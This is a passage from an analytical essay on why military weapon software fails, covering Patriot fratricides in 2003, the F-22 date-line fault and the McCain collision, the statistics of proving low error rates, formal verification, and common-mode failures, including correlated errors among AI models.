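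Patriot crews' trust in the software made sense for the war the Army had prepared them for. In a heavy missile attack, most alarms would be real and any delay could be fatal. In Iraq, however, Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software detected every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, almost a third of the total. In an attack by 900 missiles, with the same number of flights, those four would be less than half a percent of all alarms. The board pointed out that possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so the real number of chances for error was far higher than 41,000.

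The crew also had little to check the software against. The Defense Science Board found that the links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors did not yet exist, and that a battery could be "very much alone." Officials had tended to assume that Patriots, Aegis ships and airborne radar planes were all sharing and comparing their tracks. In this case, a better network might have prevented the accident if another sensor had been following the Tornado and its data had contradicted the software in time.

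People knew beforehand about each weakness that contributed to the Tornado's loss, although Scharre treats it as a normal accident because the software, IFF and the crew all had to fail together. Operational tests had shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had neither corrected this nor included it in operator training. IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. The crew's minute-long decision followed from how the Army meant crews to use the system. With all three weaknesses present and thousands of friendly aircraft overhead, a shootdown was predictable, even if nobody could have predicted which aircraft would be hit.

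A day or two later, a Patriot radar near Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the radar with a HARM missile without hurting its crew. The Air Force said the pilot had not known it was a Patriot. Other pilots were less apologetic. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that one said Patriots had been "locking us up on a regular basis" and that there was now one fewer radar to do it. Pilots widely knew about the danger, though perhaps the people who could have changed the radar's behavior did not.

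UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last email home. On April 2, a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala as he returned from a mission, killing him.

After the Tornado incident, commanders kept Patriot batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. According to Scharre, one battery's screens then showed an incoming ballistic missile, and the operator brought the system to "ready" in case the crew needed to fire. The operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was also in auto-fire mode, which made it a supervised autonomous weapon that would attack any threat as soon as it was ready. The battery fired at a missile that did not exist, and the interceptor's seeker may have found White's aircraft because it was nearby.

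The false track probably came from several Patriot radars working close together. Ding describes how radars following the same aircraft can interfere with one another and produce what looks like the path of a ballistic missile, which he calls a ghost track. This can happen even when none of the radars is defective.

Central Command's investigation, by contrast, found that two batteries had mistaken the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken the standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The investigation's published summary did not explain why the batteries had made the mistake. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, likewise reports that the inquiry attributed the death to operators at two batteries. The accounts may partly agree, since the radars could have produced a ghost track by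 following White's aircraft. They still differ sharply on blame, because an operator who skips a required step is a more ordinary problem than one who follows the steps and launches a missile by accident.

Crews in Iraq had seen false missile tracks on other occasions. A journalist quoted in the AI Incident Database described being at a Patriot command post where officers were studying a threat on their screens when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" If this happened before April 2, some people in the field already knew that the screens were unreliable, although they may not have known why.

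Published figures for these incidents differ because sources count different things. Patriots fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so two of 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were fratricides, which is the figure Scharre uses. Ding adds the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot never fired, and gets three out of 12, or 25 percent. Scharre's figure is the better measure of how often Patriots fired at the wrong target, while Ding's is a fair count of how often they were involved in friendly fire, whichever side did the shooting.

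### Two navigation failures

In February 2007, F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan lost their navigation and several other computer functions when they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii, and nobody was hurt. Apparently no one had foreseen the fault, although the switch from west to east longitude was well known and a simulated crossing on the ground could have revealed the problem.

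On August 21, 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, the captain had put the steering system into a backup mode that let several stations take control, and the crew lost track of which station was controlling which propeller. Sailors had previously disabled the system's touch screen to avoid accidental rudder changes, and they ignored alerts because the displays were hard to read. Ding reports that the controls conflicted with principles held by the Navy's own equipment design specialists, whom nobody had consulted. The crew was also tired and poorly trained on the system, a problem already familiar in the Navy's Pacific forces.

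### An explanation that starts with the developers

Ding argues that both Perrow and the high-reliability school look for causes too late, because they concentrate on how people run a dangerous technology once it is in service. By then the contractor and the officials who bought it have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. One study of military aviation accidents estimated that 70 to 90 percent of those decisions are made in the earliest stage of design alone.

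Ding argues for an alternative, software development lifecycle theory, in which accidents become more likely when a system's users have little say until it is almost finished. The American military has usually bought software using the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, the contractor designs and builds the software, and crews try it only in the final tests. Aegis followed this model. Jaffe recalled that RCA sent the Navy its specification and then had a single meeting about it, which lasted a few hours.

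Late feedback can cause accidents in several ways. Developers may design screens that make sense in an office but not in battle. They may not learn how crews use a weapon, as when Patriot officials assumed that nobody would leave the system running for days. If crews find a hazard in the final tests, the basic design may be too expensive to change. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot operators for the Army, told Ding that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army gave soldiers the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

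Ding tested the theory on accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the older theories. He looked for dangers that people already knew about, that came from how the software was developed, and that more training could not have removed. If he found them, the older theories would be missing something even in their best cases.

He also included a successful repair. In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul, and the US Air Force scheduled flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit. The tool had never handled so many flights, and it began to fail. Kessel Run's engineers repaired it within 12 hours, testing their changes on a separate copy while liaison officers relayed what users needed. The program Kessel Run had replaced, which Lockheed Martin began in 2006, still had little contact with its users a decade later.

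The airlift is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but much weaker evidence about accidents, because the software did fail and there was no second airlift using a waterfall tool to compare it with. Ding acknowledges that the case covers only one mission and that the likely harm was limited, for instance to an aircraft having to land in the wrong country because no tanker was available. A correction that took 12 hours would have come too late for a Patriot crew with one minute to decide.

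The accidents have a related weakness as evidence. They all involved the waterfall model, but so did most American weapon software of the period, including software that never contributed to an accident. The model's presence in every accident therefore does not show how much it raised the risk. The details of the cases support Ding better, because they show that people noticed specific faults and could not get them changed. The table sorts the accidents by how much people knew beforehand, and its last column gives a judgment about which explanation fits best.

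| Accident | Already known | Not foreseen | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Accuracy fell as the clock ran | Any battery running for 100 hours | Developers' ignorance of how crews used it, and a vague warning |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Altitude trend was hard to read | Possibly, the reused track number | Late user feedback, with some crew error and perhaps a system accident |
| Tornado, 2003 | Poor IFF and misclassified aircraft | Very little | Late user feedback and automation bias |
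| F-16, 2003 | Radars often locked on to friendly aircraft | Very little | Poor IFF and weak coordination |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Perhaps that false tracks occurred | How the track, the "ready" order and auto-fire would combine | System accident |
| F-22, 2007 | Nothing, apparently | Effect of the date line | Component failure |
| McCain, 2017 | Confusing controls and poor training | Very little | Late user feedback and poor crew preparation |

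The Dhahran failure supports Ding's argument less well than he suggests. He writes that the Army did not give the correction priority because it doubted that anyone would run the system for so long. GAO, however, reports that the correction was ready five days after the Israeli data arrived, then took ten days to reach Saudi Arabia because of wartime transport. Feedback from users to programmers worked quickly in this case, but the message back to the crews failed, and a better way of writing software would not have fixed that. Frequent corrections also disrupt operations. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each change took a battery out of action for at least an hour or two.

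Ding's case against the high-reliability school is also uneven. He is persuasive about the Tornado, since a more experienced Patriot crew would still have had only a minute to decide and an unreliable IFF. McCain supports him even more strongly. High-reliability theorists value the freedom of experienced people to depart from procedures, but the captain's habit of using the backup mode removed safeguards. On Vincennes, though, the officer advising Rogers had the correct altitude on his own console and never looked. Training in how to confirm a report might have prompted him to check, regardless of what RCA had chosen to show on the large screen.

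Perrow's theory explains most of these accidents poorly, because people already knew about the main dangers. Ding does not reject it entirely. He suggests bad procurement may be one reason militaries end up with complex, tightly coupled weapons, in which case the two theories describe different stages of the same problem.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory best, as Ding accepts. The interference appeared only when several batteries worked close together and tracked the same aircraft, so crews testing a single Patriot would not have seen it, however early the developers had invited them. The standby order, meant to prevent another fratricide, left the crew one step away from an automatic launch. Developers could still have addressed part of the problem in advance. An operator who prepares a weapon to fire needs to know whether it will then fire by itself, and trials with crews under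 pressure could have revealed that some operators did not know. With a separate command to fire, the ghost track might have caused only a false alarm.

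## Why testing misses rare interactions

A test of one Patriot battery could not have revealed the radar interference that probably led to the F/A-18's loss. Even with the right equipment on the range, testers can easily miss a fault that occurs one time in a million.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon has the same small probability, p, of making a dangerous error in each trial, and the trials are independent and resemble real use. The chance of completing n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. If p is larger than about 3/n, this chance is less than 5 percent. Testers who see no errors in n trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. (The 3 is a rounded logarithm: (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which falls to 0.05 when np is about 3.)

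Thirty successful firings in a row rule out only error rates above roughly 10 percent. To show that a weapon errs less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

These numbers matter because a weapon in service may have many chances to go wrong. The Defense Science Board based its remark about millions of possible encounters in 2003 on 60 Patriot batteries and the 41,000 coalition flights. If every battery could have detected every flight, there would have been 2.46 million possible encounters. Nobody knows the real number, so the table uses a round figure of two million.

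| Errors per encounter | Clean trials needed to show a lower rate | Average errors in 2 million encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 20 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 0.02 | 2% |

A Patriot system that misjudged one friendly aircraft in a million would seem very safe, but it would still average two errors over two million encounters. To show in advance that the error rate was no higher than one in a million, the Army would have needed more error-free encounters than the 2003 Iraq war produced. Patriots did shoot down two friendly aircraft in that war, but the match with the calculated average means little because both the error rate and the number of encounters are assumptions.

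### Two papers from 1993

Engineers had worked through the same problem for airliners and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that barely met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

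Engineers can try to shorten testing by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six rounds of repair. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

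Their calculation about joint failures comes closest to Perrow's concern. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system fails only if two versions are wrong at once. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

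Testing is more feasible for software that acts rarely. If a program handles one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to reach the airliner standard in 16 days. A weapon that makes a few separate decisions on each mission might benefit, but a radar that updates its tracks many times a second would not.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If engineers know only that a program has run for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A program that had run for 1,000 hours without failure would have about a 9 percent chance of lasting 10,000 more. Knowing how the contractor built the software improves these odds only modestly. By a similar calculation, a development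 method that had succeeded in ten projects out of ten would still have a 1 in 12 chance of failing on the next.

Littlewood and Strigini showed why testing brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In tests of one command and control system, running time increased nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures increased less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

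Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the simple, conservative designs that prevent accidents may lose to an enemy with better technology. But by the Patriot figures, even a standard much less demanding than the one for airliners can require millions of trials, and each trial may involve real aircraft.

### Counting the interactions

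The Army's NGC2 network runs more than 40 applications. Forty applications form 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and 91,390 groups of four, and any of these groups might interact badly. The order of events can matter too. If four applications each send one message, the messages can arrive in 24 orders, so groups of four alone produce about 2.2 million cases.

Each application also has its own faults. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 where internal testing was rigorous. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and needed teams of engineers to check it.

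The strongest evidence that testers can cope with rare interactions comes from Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. They analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, counted how many conditions it took to trigger each failure, and compared the results with earlier studies. No failure needed more than six.

Testing every pair of settings could have found 97 percent of the flaws behind 109 medical device recalls, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70 percent of the failures. Serious failures can also have simple causes. On the American cruiser Yorktown, a zero in one database field led to a division by zero that crashed the ship's network and disabled the ship.

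These results matter because one test can cover many combinations at once. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. The device has 10^20 possible settings, far too many to try, and 48,450,000 combinations of values for groups of four inputs. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of those combinations. In principle 10,000 tests could cover them all, and in practice about 20,000 might be enough.

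The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls a set of tests arranged in this way a covering array. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in multiple studies, tests of every four-way to six-way combination found all the faults that exhaustive testing found, but that such tests cannot guarantee finding every defect. For the Army's network, suppose each of 40 applications can be working, slow or sending bad data. A few hundred well-chosen tests might cover every group of four applications in every mix of these states. An army could easily run that many, and it should do so before concluding that the interactions are too numerous to check.

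This weakens the claim that nobody could find dangerous interactions in advance. Even the F/A-18 shootdown needed only about four conditions: radars close together, an aircraft that several of them were tracking, a battery in auto-fire mode, and an order to ready the battery.

But a covering array contains only the conditions that testers thought to list. Someone would have had to think of varying the distance between batteries, just as someone testing the F-22 would have had to think of the International Date Line.

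The failure data may also make software look simpler than it is. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls gave enough detail to work out which conditions triggered the failure, and failures with many causes are the hardest to reproduce and describe. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for real-time software and other programs that depend on the order of events. Weapon control software is usually in that group.

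Researchers tested every pair of input values in software that autonomously planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. The tests found over 80 percent of two kinds of planning error, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and its interfaces.

### Learned software, updates and test ranges

Covering tests rely on grouping similar inputs. A tester might divide altitude into low, medium and high and assume that one value in each band stands for the rest. This is reasonable for much ordinary software but unsafe for a neural network that recognizes objects in images, because a tiny change in the image can alter its output. An image also has far too many possible combinations of pixel values to list, and there is no obvious way to divide them into groups that the network will treat alike.

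Engineers can restrict a learned component to its operational design domain, the conditions it can handle, such as daylight or open desert. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) say that checking such a domain is "very challenging and an open research question." They suggest warning the operator when the system nears the edge of its domain, but acknowledge that the edge could be hard to detect.

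Software updates create a different problem because each one produces a partly new program. Suppose a force records 100,000 trials without an error each month and updates the software every month. If engineers count only the trials since the last update, they can never show an error rate below about 1 in 33,000, however many years the weapon stays in use. Older trials still provide some evidence if the change was small. But a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removed, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the software for a long time afterward.

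AI-assisted programming is likely to make updates more frequent. The Pentagon's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software," which sets procedures for AI-assisted development, took effect on September 8, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Faster repairs are valuable in war, but they leave less time to gather evidence about each version.

The 3/n rule also assumes that trials resemble real use. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects around Patriots in Iraq at 4,000 to one. A range test in which most targets are missiles would provide little evidence of how a battery behaves when almost everything overhead is friendly. Matching that ratio would require flying thousands of friendly aircraft past the battery for every target missile. Ranges also keep civilian traffic away for safety, which removes some of the objects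 that a weapon most needs to recognize.

Better tests also help only if someone acts on the results, which did not happen when exercises exposed the Patriot's IFF problem.

### American rules and the people who apply them

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, addressed several of these problems. It required realistic tests of hardware and software, including a search for unexpected behavior in complex surroundings. Weapons had to work against an enemy who adapts. After any later change, testers had to rerun software checks to confirm that safety features still worked, and they had to test any new operating state.

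Senior officials had to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempted some supervised systems, such as those that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary could waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The 2023 directive set no maximum error rate. Officials are to minimize the probability and consequences of failure, and they decide how much testing is enough. A single limit would suit few weapons, since a torpedo in an empty sea and a drone over a city pose very different risks. But without one, a program can pass after a few dozen trials that rule out only very high error rates.

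President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need only an update. These definitions affect safety because they determine which weapons go through the senior review.

According to Hall (2017) in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, any munition that a US service could use in joint operations needs a joint safety review. The initial work should be complete before the main engineering phase begins, while changes are still cheaper. Hall, then an analyst for the Joint Staff, also wanted more simulation and experiments because operators were finding it increasingly hard to predict how a system would perform against an enemy who adapts.

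Someone must also judge whether the tests are realistic. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give the defense secretary and lawmakers a view independent of the officials developing a weapon. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He wrote in a memo that this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year.

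The armed services have their own test organizations, so testing continues after the cuts to the office, but with less outside scrutiny. A staff of 46 has less time to ask whether a range had enough friendly aircraft or whether a contractor's simulation left out something important. These questions matter most when there are too few trials to settle the issue, and even a larger staff could not have run millions of live trials.

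The Pentagon wants to field weapons sooner. In November 2026 it issued guidance to reform its lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A memo the following month set near-term deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A rare fault may take a long time to appear, and a deadline limits how long testers can wait for it, even if quicker approval does not reduce the number of tests.

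### Simulation, gradual fielding and fewer encounters

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. If a simulated encounter takes one minute, 1,000 computers can run three million of them in 50 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had changed the limits of testing. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted.

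A simulator can combine effects in surprising ways, but only effects its designers included. If they left out interference between radars, it won't show the false radar contacts, or ghost tracks, that this interference can cause. Armed forces therefore need to compare simulated results with field data, especially from exercises in which many systems operate together.

A military can also field a weapon in stages. For example, it might start with a few batteries and require a person to approve every shot, then relax these limits as hours without a failure accumulate. If nothing else is known about the system, as Littlewood and Strigini assume, a stage that doubles the total running time has only an even chance of passing without a failure, while one that adds 10 percent has about a 91 percent chance. Expansion should therefore be gradual, although a failure does less harm when a person can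 still block the shot.

Air defense batteries could gather evidence faster by running their targeting software on live radar data with the launchers disconnected. Each friendly aircraft that the software marked as a target would count as an error, and nobody would be hurt. But peacetime traffic does not include jamming, damaged transponders or frightened crews. War can also suddenly multiply the number of encounters, as when Patriots met 41,000 friendly flights in about 30 days.

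The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which can reduce errors even if the weapon's error rate is unproven. If corridors kept nine out of ten aircraft away from the batteries, two million encounters would become 200,000. At one error per million encounters, the average number of errors would fall from two to 0.2. Making the weapon ten times more reliable would have the same effect, but the Army would need 30 million error-free trials to demonstrate that improvement. Corridors cannot protect a pilot who is lost or has to leave the route, so they reduce but do not eliminate the need for a reliable weapon.

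### What a proof can cover

Formal verification avoids the sampling problem. Engineers state a property of a program precisely, such as never reading beyond the end of its memory, and prove mathematically that the property holds for every permitted input. The proof rules out any fault that would violate the property, even one that would appear only once in a billion runs.

The main obstacle to formal proof has long been the labor it requires. It took 20 person-years to prove that seL4, a small operating system core, was correct. The tools had improved by 2011. That year, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Military programs could still use proofs to remove whole classes of faults from the components they depend on, including some that an intruder could exploit.

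A proof covers only the statement that engineers chose to prove. If they prove that a software component can never crash with a memory error, they have not shown that a larger system will use the component correctly.

A proof that software meets its specification, the statement of what it should do, cannot correct a wrong specification. The Patriot's clock at Dhahran worked as its programmers had written it. They expected the system to run for only a few hours, and a proof that its timing was accurate for that long would have been correct but would not have saved the barracks. The specification would have had to cover 100 hours.

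Proofs are most useful for simple prohibitions. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a design in which a certain output can occur only if two modules agree. Engineers could similarly prove that a launcher never fires without a separate command to fire, whatever false tracks it receives. They would not have to list everything that might cause a false track, so such a proof is well suited to the accidents that Perrow worried about. It does not ensure that the person giving the command has accurate information about the target.

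Interactions between systems are harder to cover because a proof about one component depends on assumptions about the others. A proof might show that one application handles every track correctly if the track's timestamp is right, but another application might send timestamps from a clock that has drifted. Both applications could still pass their own checks. Engineers can extend the proof to cover the connection between them, but they must do this for every connection that matters and repeat it whenever either application changes.

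Some interactions do not pass through a software connection. The Patriot radars interfered with one another through the air, so a proof that ruled out ghost tracks would need a mathematical model of radio interference on the battlefield. If the model omitted it, the proof could be correct and the ghost tracks would still appear.

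## One flaw shared by a whole fleet

In a common-mode failure, one cause disables or misleads several supposedly independent units at once. Identical drones running the same software are especially prone to this. If tests show that a drone fails on one mission in 1,000, that rate doesn't show whether the drones will fail one at a time or all together.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers often estimate the risk of common-mode failure with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides each unit's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A share β comes from causes that hit all the units, and the rest comes from causes that hit one unit alone:

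p = (1 − β)p + βp

Suppose a force sends 1,000 drones on each mission, and each drone has a 0.001 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, one drone fails per mission on average. The chance that ten or more fail on the same mission is about one in nine million, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is one in 10^3000.

If β is 0.1, each drone has a 0.0009 chance of failing alone, and there is a 0.0001 chance of a failure that hits them all. The average is still one failure per mission (0.9 from individual failures, plus 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 from shared ones). But about once in 10,000 missions, the whole fleet fails together. A force that flew ten such missions a day could expect this within three years.

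| β | Average individual failures per mission | Chance that all 1,000 fail on a mission | Chance of this at least once in 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 in 10,000 | 26% |

Tests of single drones cannot distinguish between these rows, because a drone fails once in 1,000 missions in every row. By the 3/n rule, a military would need 30,000 fleet missions, or 30 million drone flights, without a shared failure to show that the risk of one was below one in 10,000.

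Engineers estimate β from failure records, expert judgment or checklists. The checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of 1 to 10 percent for sensors and 0.5 to 5 percent for the logic that processes their signals. These figures come from industrial equipment, where parts wear out or break one by one. Software does not wear out, and every copy of a program has the same faults. If all the drones meet the condition that triggers a software fault, β for such failures could be close to 100 percent.

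The model is also too simple, because it assumes that a shared cause always affects every unit. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factors, which are the things units have in common. When the F-22s lost their navigation at the International Date Line, the root cause was a software fault, and the coupling factors were the shared software and the shared route. Scharre reports that the fault affected eight aircraft. An F-22 that stayed on one side of the line could have had the same fault without trouble that day.

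### Whether people make the same mistakes

A fleet that stops working can lose a battle, but one that misidentifies targets can kill large numbers of friendly troops or civilians. Scharre therefore asks militaries to consider a weapon type's aggregate damage potential, the harm that all the units in operation could do if they failed. If 200 drones carried six missiles each and mistook the same type of friendly vehicle for an enemy launcher, they could make up to 1,200 wrong attacks.

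He contrasts this with human error. Different people in the same situation may reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. On this view, a fleet of autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than a human force even if each weapon erred less often than a person.

But people who share training or a false belief also make the same mistakes. Operators at two nuclear plants, Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, reacted in the same way to nearly the same fault. Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same software. A false intelligence report that the enemy is moving rockets in white trucks may lead thousands of soldiers to suspect white trucks.

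The best-known experiment on independent human error involved weapon software. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Engineers had hoped to run several versions side by side and accept the majority's answer, a method called N-version programming.

Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases.

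Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in theory but not always after a computer has rounded the numbers. Some mistakes appeared at both universities, so they did not come from one teacher or one group of friends. The student with the most real-time software experience also wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same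 places.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some of the critics described the work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the method could be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assumed independent failures, not that it was useless. The programs had at most 1,004 lines, most of the students had little professional experience, and the result might not extend to other problems.

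Scharre's contrast is therefore one of degree. A forecasting study gives a rough idea of the difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three AI models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging N of them is as good as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters, and the three AI models to about 1.2.

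Soldiers also have more chances to discover a shared mistake. They fire at different moments, see different surroundings and may hear over the radio that the last truck was friendly. A fully autonomous drone that is out of contact will keep acting on the same error.

### What the drones have in common

Target-recognition software is the most obvious component for a fleet to share. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, observe that there is often only one "best" model for a given set of data. If every program buys that model, its weaknesses become a single point of failure for them all. A military that retrains a commercial model for its own targets changes only a small part of the network, so flaws in the original may remain.

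A correct program can still fail on every drone that runs it if the data is wrong. Suppose an ally brings a new vehicle to the front, and the closest match in the drones' target library is an enemy rocket launcher. Every drone with that library may then attack the vehicle, even if different companies built the drones. An old map that marks a hospital as a barracks would have a similar effect.

Counting suppliers is a poor way to measure diversity because two rival companies may use the same chip, code library or trained model. The Army's NGC2 network has dozens of vendors, but two divisions now depend on one common data layer.

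Drones of different makes may also depend on the same satellite navigation system. If its signal is wrong, they can all misjudge their position by a similar distance. An enemy can cause such errors deliberately. A drone can check its position separately by comparing the ground with a stored map, as long as the map and camera work in the conditions where it is flying.

An update can add a fault to many machines almost at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new threat-detection data to its software on Windows computers, according to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The Hacker News (2024) reported that the new data called for 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20, a mismatch that CrowdStrike's checks had missed. As a result, the software tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and the computers crashed and kept rebooting.

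CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that these were less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, yet the failure disrupted hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the file did not repair the crashed devices, and it took until July 29 for about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online.

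The outage is a useful guide to how fast a shared fault can spread, although many weapons, unlike office computers, do not take updates over the internet. One small mismatch spread faster than people could notice and stop it. That fault was easy to detect because the computers stopped working, but an update that made drones slightly more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank might go unnoticed until they attacked a tractor.

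A military can limit this risk by updating ten drones first and waiting before it updates the other 990. That would probably catch a fault that crashes every machine at once, but it would not have caught the F-22 fault unless one of the first aircraft updated had crossed the date line.

### Different AI models, similar errors

Buying AI models from several companies may not prevent shared flaws. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did the more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A military that buys the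 best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

Voting among models does not always help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

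Results for code are more encouraging. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 23 combinations of tool and model in each of three programming languages, obtained 48 working programs and ran a million tests on them. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, against an expected 115. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. When checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

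Voting still reduced the failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting overruled one bad program very well, but it could not help when two of the three made the same error.

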